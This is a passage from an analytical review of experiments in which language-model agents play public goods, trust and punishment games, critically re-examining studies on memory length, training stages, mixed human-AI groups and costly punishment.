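The fourth test separated the effect of the record's content from the effect of its length, but only in the trust game. Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds and replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole cause of the drop in cooperation.

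Finally, they removed the written reasoning and asked only for a choice. They report that this usually weakened the decline. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it, but for each model they highlighted the game with the largest gap.

In the public goods game, removing the written reasoning made much less difference to most models. As the record grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-120B's giving fell by 71 points both with and without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's fell by 38 points with reasoning and 35 without, and Llama 4 Scout's by 37 and 30. The decline disappeared without reasoning only for Mistral 7B. Gemma 3 12B gave nothing without reasoning, whether it saw two rounds or 80. Both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and asking them only for a choice may not have stopped them from reasoning first.

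The results for three visible rounds also look suspicious. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 79.2 per cent of the time when it could see three rounds, and never with any other number visible. Several other models' rates jump at three rounds to roughly what they are with reasoning, so some of those runs may have included reasoning by mistake.

### Where in training the decline appears

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared versions of seven open models from successive stages of training. Each model had up to about 8 billion parameters. Developers train the base version first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds with a record of either two or 40 past rounds, and the prompt again gave a 99 per cent chance of another round.

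Across six two-option games, a longer record of past rounds lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the final training step. Most of the increase in this effect came with supervised fine-tuning, when the models learn to follow instructions. Cooperation rose with the longer record in five of the seven base models and fell in all fourteen later versions.

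In the public goods game, training also changed how models responded to the cost of giving. The table shows the seven models' average giving with the 40-round record.

| Version | Return of 0.8 per token | Return of 0.6 | Return of 0.5 | Return of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| After preference or reward training | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% |

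The base versions contributed somewhat more than half the time, whatever the return. A model choosing almost at random would do the same, and it would have no cooperative habit for a long record to weaken. Part of what Liu and colleagues call an amplified memory curse may therefore be the difference between a model that largely ignores the game and one that responds to the payoffs, the record and the instruction to maximize its total. But the base versions weren't equally indifferent in every game, and they cooperated about 87 per cent of the time in a game where a project needed enough contributors to succeed.

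Teo found the opposite, that instruction-tuned models gave more than base models. His neutral wording set no goal, whereas *CoopShift* asked for the highest long-run payoff, so instruction tuning may strengthen whichever behaviour the prompt suggests. Liu and colleagues also gave several model versions identical past records and varied only whether the instructions described a final round or possible further play, which changed the models' choices. By contrast, Teo's 32B model showed near-constant giving, even though it is much larger than the *CoopShift* models.

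### Showing players more of their group

The record can also cover more players. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B play 20 rounds of six games, including a public goods game. By default, each player saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. Ilami and Heydari then added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one player see another's past actions, so that with all 90 every player could see the past actions of every other.

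The public goods group earned the most with no links. Earnings tended to fall, though not steadily, as links increased toward full visibility. In games where players gain by making the same choice or by learning from one another's trials, more links tended to help or make no difference. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson found that among people, too, seeing more contributions can raise or lower giving.

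With 40 links, the results depended on who saw whom. The worst arrangement in the public goods game was two tight clusters of players joined by a narrow bridge. Ilami and Heydari suggest that these clusters protected free riding, whereas theories of cooperation in networks often predict that clusters protect people who give, because givers mostly meet one another. Their study ran only 12 games per setting, on one small model, so giving rather than free riding might spread through the same links with another model.

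### Retaliation, calculation or imitation?

A long record could lower giving because a model retaliates for what other players did in earlier rounds, because it calculates that giving won't raise its payoff, or because it continues the pattern it sees.

Retaliation can increase with record length even if the model doesn't become less forgiving. Suppose three players mean to give every round, but each keeps its point by mistake 1 per cent of the time. A two-round record then has a 94 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and an 80-round record only a 9 per cent chance. A player that retaliates whenever it sees a mistake in the record will therefore retaliate far more often with the longer one. The word counts don't suggest growing anger. Between two rounds and 80, the frequency of words about risk and betrayal changed by at most 11 per cent in the five models Liu and colleagues report,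 while words about cooperation became 7 to 57 per cent less frequent.

Some written reasoning looks like calculation. With 20 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B planned to keep its point until both other players gave in the same round. A player that expects its partners to keep their points earns more by keeping its own, but if all three copies follow this plan, none of them gives first. Giving alone for one round loses a player half a point, while restarting full cooperation would bring it an extra half point in each of the roughly 99 rounds still expected. Giving alone therefore raises expected earnings if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of restarting cooperation. A model that never tries is probably not calculating very far ahead, although *CoopShift* shows that trained models respond to the size of the return.

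Imitation fits the widest range of results. In *The Memory Curse*, four of the seven models either always gave or never gave when they saw one past round, as they would if they kept repeating whatever the group had settled into. By round 500, with 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning just copied the previous round's entry, and the model then made the same choice. Qwen2.5-Coder, with an equally long record, wrote that the players had mostly given and chose to keep giving. Ilami and Heydari also found that players in the public goods game tended to move towards the past choices of the players they could see, beyond the trend in the whole group.

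The trust-game test suggests that models respond to more than the latest rounds. The two most recent rounds in the record were real and the 78 older ones were invented, and the invented rounds raised cooperation. But once a model began to cooperate, the recent rounds also became cooperative, so the test doesn't show how much each part of the record affected the model's choices.

A fixed record of past rounds could show whether a model in a public goods game retaliates, calculates ahead or copies what it sees. Suppose the partners in the record kept their points for 70 rounds and then gave for the last ten. A retaliator would keep its point, while a model that calculates ahead would probably give, since its partners are now cooperating. A model that copies most of the record would keep its point, and one that copies the latest rounds would give. Repeating the test with the two phases reversed,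 and with different returns on contributions, would distinguish models that make the same choice for different reasons.

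## What happens in groups that mix different players?

GPT-4o contributed in nearly all its single-round games, but testing whether it contributes unconditionally requires a group in which others hold back. Li and Shirado created such groups by mixing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that contributed in only 20 of 100 single-round games.

### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

The experiment tested groups of four in all five possible mixes, from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, and ran each mix 100 times for ten rounds. The payoffs were those of the single-round game, in which each contribution of 100 points returns 50 to every player. After each round, each model was told how many of the others had given and how much it had earned, then received another 100 points to play again with the same group. The first prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and the models were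 never told how many rounds there would be.

All-GPT-4o groups gave throughout and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups gave about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. These totals must exclude the endowments, because four players who never gave would already hold 4,000 points after ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so GPT-4o gave in 98 per cent of its decisions. With the endowments included, the all-GPT-4o groups finished with 7,932 points and the all-o1 groups with 4,740, or about 60 per cent as much. The ratio of the published totals is 19 per cent.

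In groups with two of each model, 57.5 per cent of the players gave in the first round, which is the average of 95 per cent for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for o1. Giving then settled below 50 per cent. GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on and o1 gave somewhat more, but GPT-4o's fall must have been larger because the group's rate dropped. GPT-4o's giving fell faster when the group contained more o1 players and stayed high among its own copies, so in this game GPT-4o is a conditional cooperator.

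The payoffs explain why o1 earns more than the other members of its group but lowers the group's total earnings. If *k* of the four players give their endowment, everyone receives 50*k* points from the pot, and players who kept theirs have another 100 points. The table shows the average first-round earnings this implies if GPT-4o gives 95 per cent of the time and o1 gives 20 per cent of the time.

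| Group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns | Group's gain over its endowments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 380 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 305 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 230 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 155 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 80 |

In every mixed group, o1 earns 75 points more than GPT-4o. Replacing a GPT-4o player with o1 raises that seat's earnings by 37.5 points and lowers each of the other three players' earnings by 37.5, so the group loses 75 points in total. Anyone choosing a model to maximize one seat's earnings would pick o1, but if everyone did so, each would earn 120 points instead of the 195 each would earn in a group of four GPT-4o players.

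o1's advantage shrinks once GPT-4o starts to hold back. When half the players in a two-and-two group give, the pot pays everyone 100 points. An o1 player that still gave 20 per cent of the time would then earn 180, less than the 198 that a player in an all-GPT-4o group earned per round. Li and Shirado likewise report that o1 earned more than its groupmates at least in the early rounds, and that the damage to the group wore the advantage away.

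The paper calls these games evolutionary, but the groups were fixed and no model spread or died out. It also draws a conclusion about reasoning models in general from groups in which o1 was the only reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking contributed in 93 per cent of the paper's single-round games, so it might have reduced GPT-4o's contributions very little.

### Four small models in one network

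Players in mixed groups don't always come to behave more alike. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, compared networks of eight agents, two from each of four small open models, with networks of eight copies of one model. Each agent started with $1.00. In each of 16 rounds, an agent could either pay 5 cents per neighbour, giving each neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. After each round, agents could drop or add links. Fardnia and colleagues call this a public goods game, but the money goes to neighbours instead of into a common pot, and the giver gets none of it back.

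They report cooperation rates for three kinds of starting network. Averaged over the three, the rates are:

| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 | 47% | 59% |
| Phi-3 | 38% | 32% |

Only Gemma 3 gave noticeably more when grouped with Mistral and Llama 3. Phi-3 gave slightly less, although its partners were more generous than before, and Mistral kept funding most of the public good. Mistral looks like an unconditional contributor and Phi-3 like a near free rider, and their contributions did not converge as those of GPT-4o and o1 did.

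Fardnia and colleagues also conclude that random networks favour cooperation, since the mixed group cooperated 76 per cent of the time in a random network and 66 per cent in a tightly clustered one. But agents started with an average of 2.5 neighbours in the random network and 6.25 in the clustered one, so cooperating in the first round cost about 12 cents and 31 cents respectively. That difference in cost could explain the difference in cooperation.

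The wording of the prompt mattered more. Agents cooperated 65 per cent of the time under a neutral prompt, 93 per cent when told to maximize society's wealth, and 89 per cent when told to maximize their own. The last result is surprising because agents told to maximize their own points gave very little in single rounds elsewhere. One possible reason is that neighbours could cut off an agent that didn't cooperate, which gave even selfish agents some reason to do so.

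### Adding players that always give

Huang and colleagues' scripted free rider did not lower GPT-3.5's contributions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead added scripted players that always contributed everything. Each group had ten players and played ten rounds. Zero, one or two players were scripted, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

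In public groups, the models saw what each player had given, while in anonymous groups they saw only the average. Half the groups expected exactly ten rounds, and half expected the game to go on indefinitely. The full design had 36 combinations, and Hu and colleagues ran each one three times, for 108 sessions.

The multiplier was 3, so each token given returned 0.3 tokens to the giver. Players started with 10 tokens, carried their wealth from round to round, and chose what share of it to give each time. If everyone always gave everything, each player's wealth would triple every round and reach 590,490 tokens after the tenth.

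Hu and colleagues state that a player earns the most by giving nothing while others cooperate. This is true of any single round, but the claim is weaker over several rounds because players carry their wealth over, so tokens given now make the other players richer and enlarge later pots. Suppose the other nine players always give 55 per cent of their wealth, about the rate at which groups without scripted givers began. Each token a player gives then returns 0.3 tokens to that player at once, about 0.45 in the next round and 0.86 in the round after that. With two or more rounds still to come, a player who wants only tokens therefore does better by giving, even if nobody reacts to the gift. Some players in this experiment may have given as an investment.

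Without scripted givers, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points a round. For the other settings, the table shows the sum of that baseline and Hu and colleagues' estimates. Only the models' contributions are counted, since they left the scripted players out of the analysis.

| Setting | Change per round | Change from round 1 to round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No scripted giver | −3.1 points | −28 points |
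| One scripted giver | −0.2 points | −2 points |
| Two scripted givers | +1.2 points | +11 points |
| No scripted giver, public play | 0 points | 0 points |

So showing each player's contribution helped about as much as adding one scripted giver. The table probably describes DeepSeek-V3 better than the other two models, because Hu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the reference in a regression that lets every effect differ by model. If that is right, contributions in groups without scripted givers fell by 4.5 points a round for GPT-4.1 and rose by 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

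There were only three runs per combination, and the models ran at temperature 0, which makes their replies nearly deterministic. Repeated runs may therefore agree closely even if a small change in the wording would alter the result.

### Why Hu and colleagues call the alignment an illusion

They use "illusion of alignment" to mean that a group can give generously, and so look as if its members have adopted a norm of cooperation, when the members are only adapting to their surroundings. They support this claim with an analysis of the models' predictions, counts of words in the models' reasoning, and a test of whether the giving carried over to new partners.

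Each round, the models predicted what share the others would give. In groups with two scripted givers, the models underestimated the others' giving by 5.0 points more than in groups with none. They also gave 4.1 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret the larger underestimate as pessimism and the lower giving as free riding on the scripted players.

But arithmetic alone produces nearly the same total. Suppose each of the eight models gives 60 per cent and the two scripted players give 100. Each model's nine groupmates then average 69 per cent, so every model gives 9 points less than its groupmates, although none has become more selfish. The two reported figures add up to 9.1 points. In a group without scripted players, such gaps average out to zero. The division between prediction and choice may still be informative, but the shortfall itself is no evidence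 that the scripted givers made the models less willing to give.

The word counts are also weak evidence. When two scripted givers were present, words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per hundred characters and words about self-interest from 1.31 to 1.29, while words about cooperation stayed at 1.75. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped worrying about risk without becoming more moral. Differences this small are statistically significant because there are thousands of texts, and they could easily come from small changes in what the models had to describe.

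To test for carry-over from earlier play, each model played one more round with "9 new strangers", no scripted givers and no record of past contributions. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 tokens out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lot, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Earlier play with scripted givers made no significant difference to these contributions, except that after public play with two scripted givers, GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more than the other effects would predict.

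This test changed the partners, the record of earlier play and the prospect of later rounds at the same time. A conditional cooperator has little reason to keep giving in a single round with strangers, so many people would probably fail such a test too, though Hu and colleagues ran no human comparison. The models also had little to carry over, because the new prompt included only a short summary of each model's beliefs. The test showed only that this summary didn't make a model more generous, so the models may still have had a norm.

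Their explanation of GPT-4.1's exception contradicts their own data. They argue that GPT-4.1 gave more in public to win approval, citing its immediate return to selfishness once play was no longer public. But it did stay more generous after one condition, public play with two scripted givers.

### People and models in one group

There seems to be no full published account of an experiment in which people and language models contribute to the same pot. The practical obstacles are small. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment run in September 2026 with 24 rooms of 20 players. GPT agents held 5, 10 or 15 of the seats in each room, people held the rest, and each room played 40 rounds. But the players chose between roads, so the experiment has no contributions to compare.

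Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran a public goods game in groups of three people and one scripted player, which the instructions presented as either a human or an AI. The scripted player gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Each player had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, contributions were multiplied by 1.5, and players saw only the group's total.

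The label made almost no difference to contributions. The estimated gap between the two conditions was half a token out of 100 (90 per cent confidence interval about −4 to +3). Contributions fell by 0.59 tokens a round under either label, and people gave more when the others had given more. Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to give less alongside an AI.

That interval is probably too narrow, because Mutzner and colleagues' analysis allows for differences between people but not between groups, although people in the same group influence one another. They describe their 236 participants as 236 group interactions, but three participants shared each group, so there were about 80 groups, or 13 for each combination of label and script.

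The scripted player's behavior also had no significant effect, which seems to differ from Hu and colleagues' result. This is partly because the analysis controls for what the others gave in the previous round, which is the main way the script affects people. Based on the estimated responses, a player that always gives everything would raise each person's contribution by about 7 tokens out of 100 over several rounds, compared with one that never gives. That is still small for a player who makes up a quarter of the group. People who see only the total can't tell whether one groupmate or the whole group is generous, whereas models in Hu and colleagues' public groups could.

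People may react more to the possibility that other people are taking advice from AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had groups of four people play a single round with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Participants who weren't allowed to use AI gave an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody else was allowed to use it either, and 7.39 when they knew that some of the others might use it, a drop of 22 per cent. (Atella-Suri and Kube report 29 per cent, which is the drop as a share of the lower figure.)

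The share of conditional cooperators, measured with the strategy method, stayed about the same. In the public goods game, participants did not expect others to give significantly less, but their beliefs about what others would consider appropriate did change significantly. These results don't clearly support the explanation that people kept their matching rules and expected less from others. Participants also felt more distant from groupmates who might be using AI.

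In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 participants play two-player games other than public goods games. People were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT could decide for the other player. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, this drop appeared only when participants knew about ChatGPT's role, not when they were unsure whether they faced a person.

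The model's behavior can offset this. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with agents that could exchange messages with them and had a selfish, cooperative or fair personality. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. If this carried over to a shared pot, a model that gives as readily as GPT-4o might be worse at keeping its human groupmates giving than one that gives in return.

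## Will models pay to punish free riders, and whom do they punish?

Costly punishment lets a player target a free rider instead of giving less to the whole group. It raises contributions only if players are willing to pay for it, they punish members who give little, and those members then give more. A group could meet one of these conditions without the others, and most experiments on language models test only one or two.

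### Paying to punish a partner who gave nothing

Li and Shirado tested whether models will pay to punish at all in a two-player game. Each player starts with 100 points and can give 50 of them to the other, who receives double. Each can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the other. The prompt said that the model had given its 50 points and the partner had given nothing, so the model held 50 points and the partner 200. The model then chose between punishing the partner (Option A) and doing nothing (Option B). This is second-party punishment, because the player who pays to punish is the one who was wronged.

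| Models (direct answer / long chain of thought) | Paid to punish, out of 100 runs | Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game, out of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 13 / 4 | 10.0 / 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 74 | 9.2 / 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 90 / 79 | 10.0 / 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 92 / 74 | 20.1 / 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 96 / 57 | 27.5 / 21.2 |

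Outside OpenAI's pair, every model paid to punish in more than half of its runs. In all five pairs, the reasoning model paid less often than its counterpart, by 9 to 39 runs out of 100.

A model's generosity is a poor predictor of whether it will punish. GPT-4o contributed in nearly every public goods game but punished in only 13 runs, while DeepSeek-R1 never contributed but paid to punish a partner for keeping points in 79 runs.

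The penalty was too small to deter anyone. A partner who gives ends the first stage with 150 points, and one who keeps everything ends with 200. Losing 30 points leaves the second partner with 170, still 20 more than giving would have earned. So a model that punished either hadn't worked out what would change the partner's behavior or wasn't trying to change it.

It could have wanted to narrow the gap. Paying 6 points to remove 30 cuts the partner's lead from 150 points to 126. Suppose a player minds each point of the partner's lead as much as losing *α* points of its own. Punishing is worthwhile when

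$$24\alpha > 6, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha > 0.25$$

At Fehr and Gächter's price of one token for every three removed, removing 30 points would cost 10, and a player would punish only if *α*, the weight on being behind, were above 0.5. Li and Shirado's price was low enough that even a mild dislike of being behind would produce high rates of punishment.

The game also had no version in which the partner gave, so it can't show whether a model would punish a partner who did. Punishing was always Option A, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of its 400 runs across the four games that offered two options, so its perfect score may reflect the option's position as much as any view of the partner. DeepSeek-V3's 90 runs are better evidence, because that model rarely chose Option A when it meant giving.

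Li and Shirado also count the ultimatum game as a test of punishment. The partner proposes how to split 100 points, and if the model rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 10 points costs the model 10 and the partner 90, a better rate than the 5 to 1 in the other game. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, which always paid to punish there, would on average have accepted any offer above about 9 points. Rejecting cost slightly more in total than punishing did in the other game, and the model started with no points, but the comparison suggests that a model's willingness to punish in one game doesn't carry over to another.

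### Whom Qwen 2.5 punishes

A test of whom models punish requires a group whose members gave different amounts. Teo ran his groups of four Qwen 2.5 copies a second time with a punishment stage copied from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. After each round, a player saw what each of the other three had given and could assign up to 10 points to each. Every point cost the player 1 token and took 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

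To measure whom the models punished, Teo used a slope, the extra punishment a member receives for each extra token given. A negative slope means low givers receive more punishment, and a positive slope means high givers do, which is antisocial punishment. The table gives contributions, in tokens out of 20, for the instruction-tuned models under neutral wording.

| Players | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 |
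|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – | – |

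Three of the six model sizes punished high givers more than low givers, and only the 32B model punished low givers more. If Teo counted punishment in points, a player in a 1.5B group who gave 10 tokens more than another would receive about 6 more punishment points and lose about 19 tokens as a result. The player already loses 6 tokens by giving the 10, so the total loss would be about 25 tokens.

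Teo warns that the slopes are unstable because they change direction between model sizes and vary considerably with the wording. The 7B model's slope changes sign between the first round and the game as a whole. Teo concludes that these models target the most conspicuous giver by reflex from the first round, but the table supports that only for the 1.5B and 14B models.

His other caveat is that the program that extracted the punishment from each reply recorded zero when it couldn't find a number. This could distort the slopes, although Teo argues that it hardly affects them because they compare one target with another. Zeros scattered at random would shrink every slope towards zero, and if the models gave unreadable answers more often for some sets of contributions than for others, the slopes could move in either direction. The zeros also make the total punishment a lower bound. Teo publishes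 no average amount, so his results don't show how willing Qwen is to pay.

A small model could produce a positive slope without trying to punish generous players. The published prompt lists the contributions, for example that A put in 14 tokens, B put in 8 and C put in 11, and then asks for an answer in the form "A=, B=, C=". A model that copied these numbers into the blanks, up to the limit of 10, would assign 10, 8 and 10 points and so punish B least. If all three of a player's groupmates did this, the slope would be 3 for contributions of up to 10 tokens, so occasional copying would be enough to produce the slope of 1.41. A model could also mistake the points for rewards and give more to those who contributed more. Asking the model what one point does to the member who receives it, before asking it to assign any, would test the second explanation.

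### Why giving didn't rise

In the last round, every size of Qwen contributed less with punishment than without it, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. People gave about 12 tokens more with punishment, but their giving without it had fallen to 3 tokens. Qwen's contributions had not fallen that far, and no size could have gained 12 tokens without passing the limit of 20. It is fairer to compare the levels groups reached when punishment was available, which were 15.2 tokens for people and 7.5 to 13.6 for the models.

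Poor aim may explain this at the three sizes that punished high givers, but not at 32B. A player loses 0.6 tokens by giving one more token. If that token reduces the punishment received by *s* points, each worth 3 tokens, giving pays when

$$3s > 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad s > 0.2$$

With a slope of −0.25, the 32B model's punishment narrowly passes this test, again assuming the slope is in points. Giving an extra token would have saved 0.75 tokens and cost 0.6, yet the 32B groups gave slightly less with punishment than without it.

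The prompts suggest a simpler reason. Teo says his appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, and the contribution prompts in it never mention punishment. They list what everyone gave in earlier rounds and what the player earned. If the models received these prompts, a player deciding how much to give could only infer that low giving might bring punishment from earnings that were lower than the contributions would explain. In the human experiments, players knew about the punishment stage when they made this decision. Teo's result may therefore show what happens when punishment exists but players haven't been told about it.

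The same problem affects his finding on retaliation. Teo correlated the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it dealt out in the next, and the result was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. He takes this to mean that the models don't retaliate. But the published punishment prompt covers only the current round, so a model that sees only this prompt doesn't know whether it was punished earlier. A person in an anonymous game at least remembers the loss and may suspect the high givers.

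Teo also changed the sanction's name, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment, while keeping its price and effect the same. The figures in the table come from the "deduction" version. No name consistently raised or lowered giving across the four sizes he tested this way.

However, giving varied widely with the name the prompt used for the sanction. At 14B, last-round giving was 5.92 tokens with "points" and 10.70 with "punishment", a larger gap than any change Teo attributes to the punishment stage itself. Giving was lower than in the games without punishment in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and name, the exception being the 7B model with "fee". The average drop across all 16 was 2.4 tokens. Adding punishment probably does reduce giving, but the size of the reduction depends on the sanction's name, which should not matter.

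### When players compete for rank

*PGG-Bench*, a tournament subtitled *Contribute & Punish* and built by the developer lechmazur, compares 18 larger models from 2024 and early 2025 in hundreds of games with punishment. Five models start with 20 tokens each and play ten rounds, carrying their balance from round to round. In each round, they post public messages, choose how much of their balance to contribute and split the pot after it is multiplied by 1.6, so a player gets back 0.32 tokens for each token contributed. Each player can then spend up to 10 tokens to punish one other player, who loses three times as much. A punishment can't take more than half of the target's balance or more than 100 tokens.

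The prompt told the models to maximize their tokens relative to the others, so punishment could help a player get ahead as well as deter free riding. A player who spends 10 tokens to remove 30 from a rival gains 20 on that rival, which can be enough to overtake a leader even in the last round, when punishment can no longer deter anyone.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which finished last in the ranking, spent an average of 20 per cent of its tokens on punishment, while several models spent about 1 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most generous contributor, had the highest average balance, 237 tokens, but ranked thirteenth. The top-ranked model, o1, averaged 154 tokens.

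lechmazur also counted how often a model punished a player who had punished it in the previous round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 Preview did so 39 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 2.7 per cent. A player who punished somebody at random in every round would hit its last attacker a quarter of the time, so the first two probably were retaliating. Unlike Teo's players, these models could identify who had attacked them.

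The published messages show several motives for choosing a target. Some models threatened free riders and players who broke a promise. Others targeted the richest player regardless of how much that player had contributed. Qwen's QwQ-32B wrote that a leader with 42 tokens had to fall to 21, a loss equal to the most that one punishment could take. In one final round, o1 proposed that the four other players each spend 10 tokens punishing the leader so that they could all overtake it. A few messages announced punishment of the highest contributor, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet told one player that it had punished them for contributing too much. These are clear cases of antisocial punishment, but lechmazur chose the messages as examples and doesn't count how often models punished each kind of target.

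A second version of the tournament had no messages. Contributions fell from 37 per cent of players' balances to 25 per cent by the ninth round, and the models punished more than twice as often as in the first version. The median player of each model finished with 4 to 12 tokens, down from 20 at the start. Contributing always increases a group's total, so only punishment can leave a group poorer than it began. A player can also lose tokens by giving more than the others, but that alone is unlikely to explain low medians in all 18 models.

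In lechmazur's view, punishment deters free riding somewhat but often sets off cycles of revenge, and DeepSeek-R1 kept giving little even when punished. The messages clearly show the revenge, but the deterrence is harder to establish because both versions of the tournament included punishment.

### More giving and lower earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, report a case in which contributions and earnings moved in opposite directions. Groups of four, made up of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, played ten rounds with a punishment stage. In some games, the players could send one another a one-word message.

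| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed raises the group's total payoff. If the contribution rate is the share of tokens given, payoffs before punishment must have risen when players could send messages, yet the final payoff fell by 57 tokens. Players must therefore have lost more than 57 extra tokens each to punishment, including what they spent punishing others. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signaled a willingness to cooperate became targets of exploitation and punishment.

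Some of the 57-token drop may be chance. Another set of their games, apparently with the same rules and no messages, averaged 211.7 tokens instead of 184.4. The drop is about twice as large as this unexplained difference.

They conclude from the results at a multiplier of 4 that messages work when the incentives reward cooperation. But with four players, giving costs nothing at that multiplier, so those games don't show whether messages or punishment can overcome a dilemma.

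In one clear example of targeting from the published reasoning, a DeepSeek-V3 player punished the lowest giver, who had contributed 10 tokens when others gave between 12 and 15. The player judged it worthwhile to pay 1 token to remove 3. The lowest giver is the expected target, but a person might not have paid to punish such a small shortfall. The player also justified the punishment by citing strategic lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had written from an earlier game.

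### Punishers who follow instructions

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied what punishment does to a population when the experimenter decides who punishes. They based their simulation on a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson from 1992. Eight copies of Llama 3 70B, in two groups of four, repeatedly ate out and split the bill. Each ordered either a cheap meal, which kept everyone's costs down, or an expensive one at the others' expense. A prompt assigned each player one of four strategies:

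- An easy-going cooperator always orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same and also punishes players who fail to punish.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.

Boyd and Richerson's answer to second-order free riding is moralists, who punish both those who break a rule and those who tolerate rule-breaking, so players who leave the punishing to others are punished too. They noted in the title of their paper that such a system can sustain cooperation "or anything else", because players are better off obeying even when the rule is harmful or pointless. A group could sustain a norm of low giving in the same way.

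After each meal, a formula decided whether a player would take over the strategy of another player chosen at random. If the other player's payoff is higher by *d* points, the probability of switching is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The chance that a player copies another's strategy is 50 per cent when their payoffs are equal, 73 per cent when the other player leads by one point and 95 per cent when the lead is three points, so a successful strategy spreads through eight players within a few meals.

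Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested two starting mixes of strategies under three punishment-cost settings, with ten meals per run. When the prompt set the cost to the target at three or six times the cost to the punisher, reluctant cooperators disappeared, leaving only players with punishing strategies. When the prompt let Llama decide the costs, reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes. The researchers infer that the model set the penalties too low to make ordering the expensive meal unprofitable.

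There were only six runs, one for each combination, so the contrast between stated and unstated costs is suggestive at best. Which of the two punishing strategies won is even less informative, because moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once nobody is left to punish. Players with equal payoffs still switch strategies half the time, so either strategy can spread by chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

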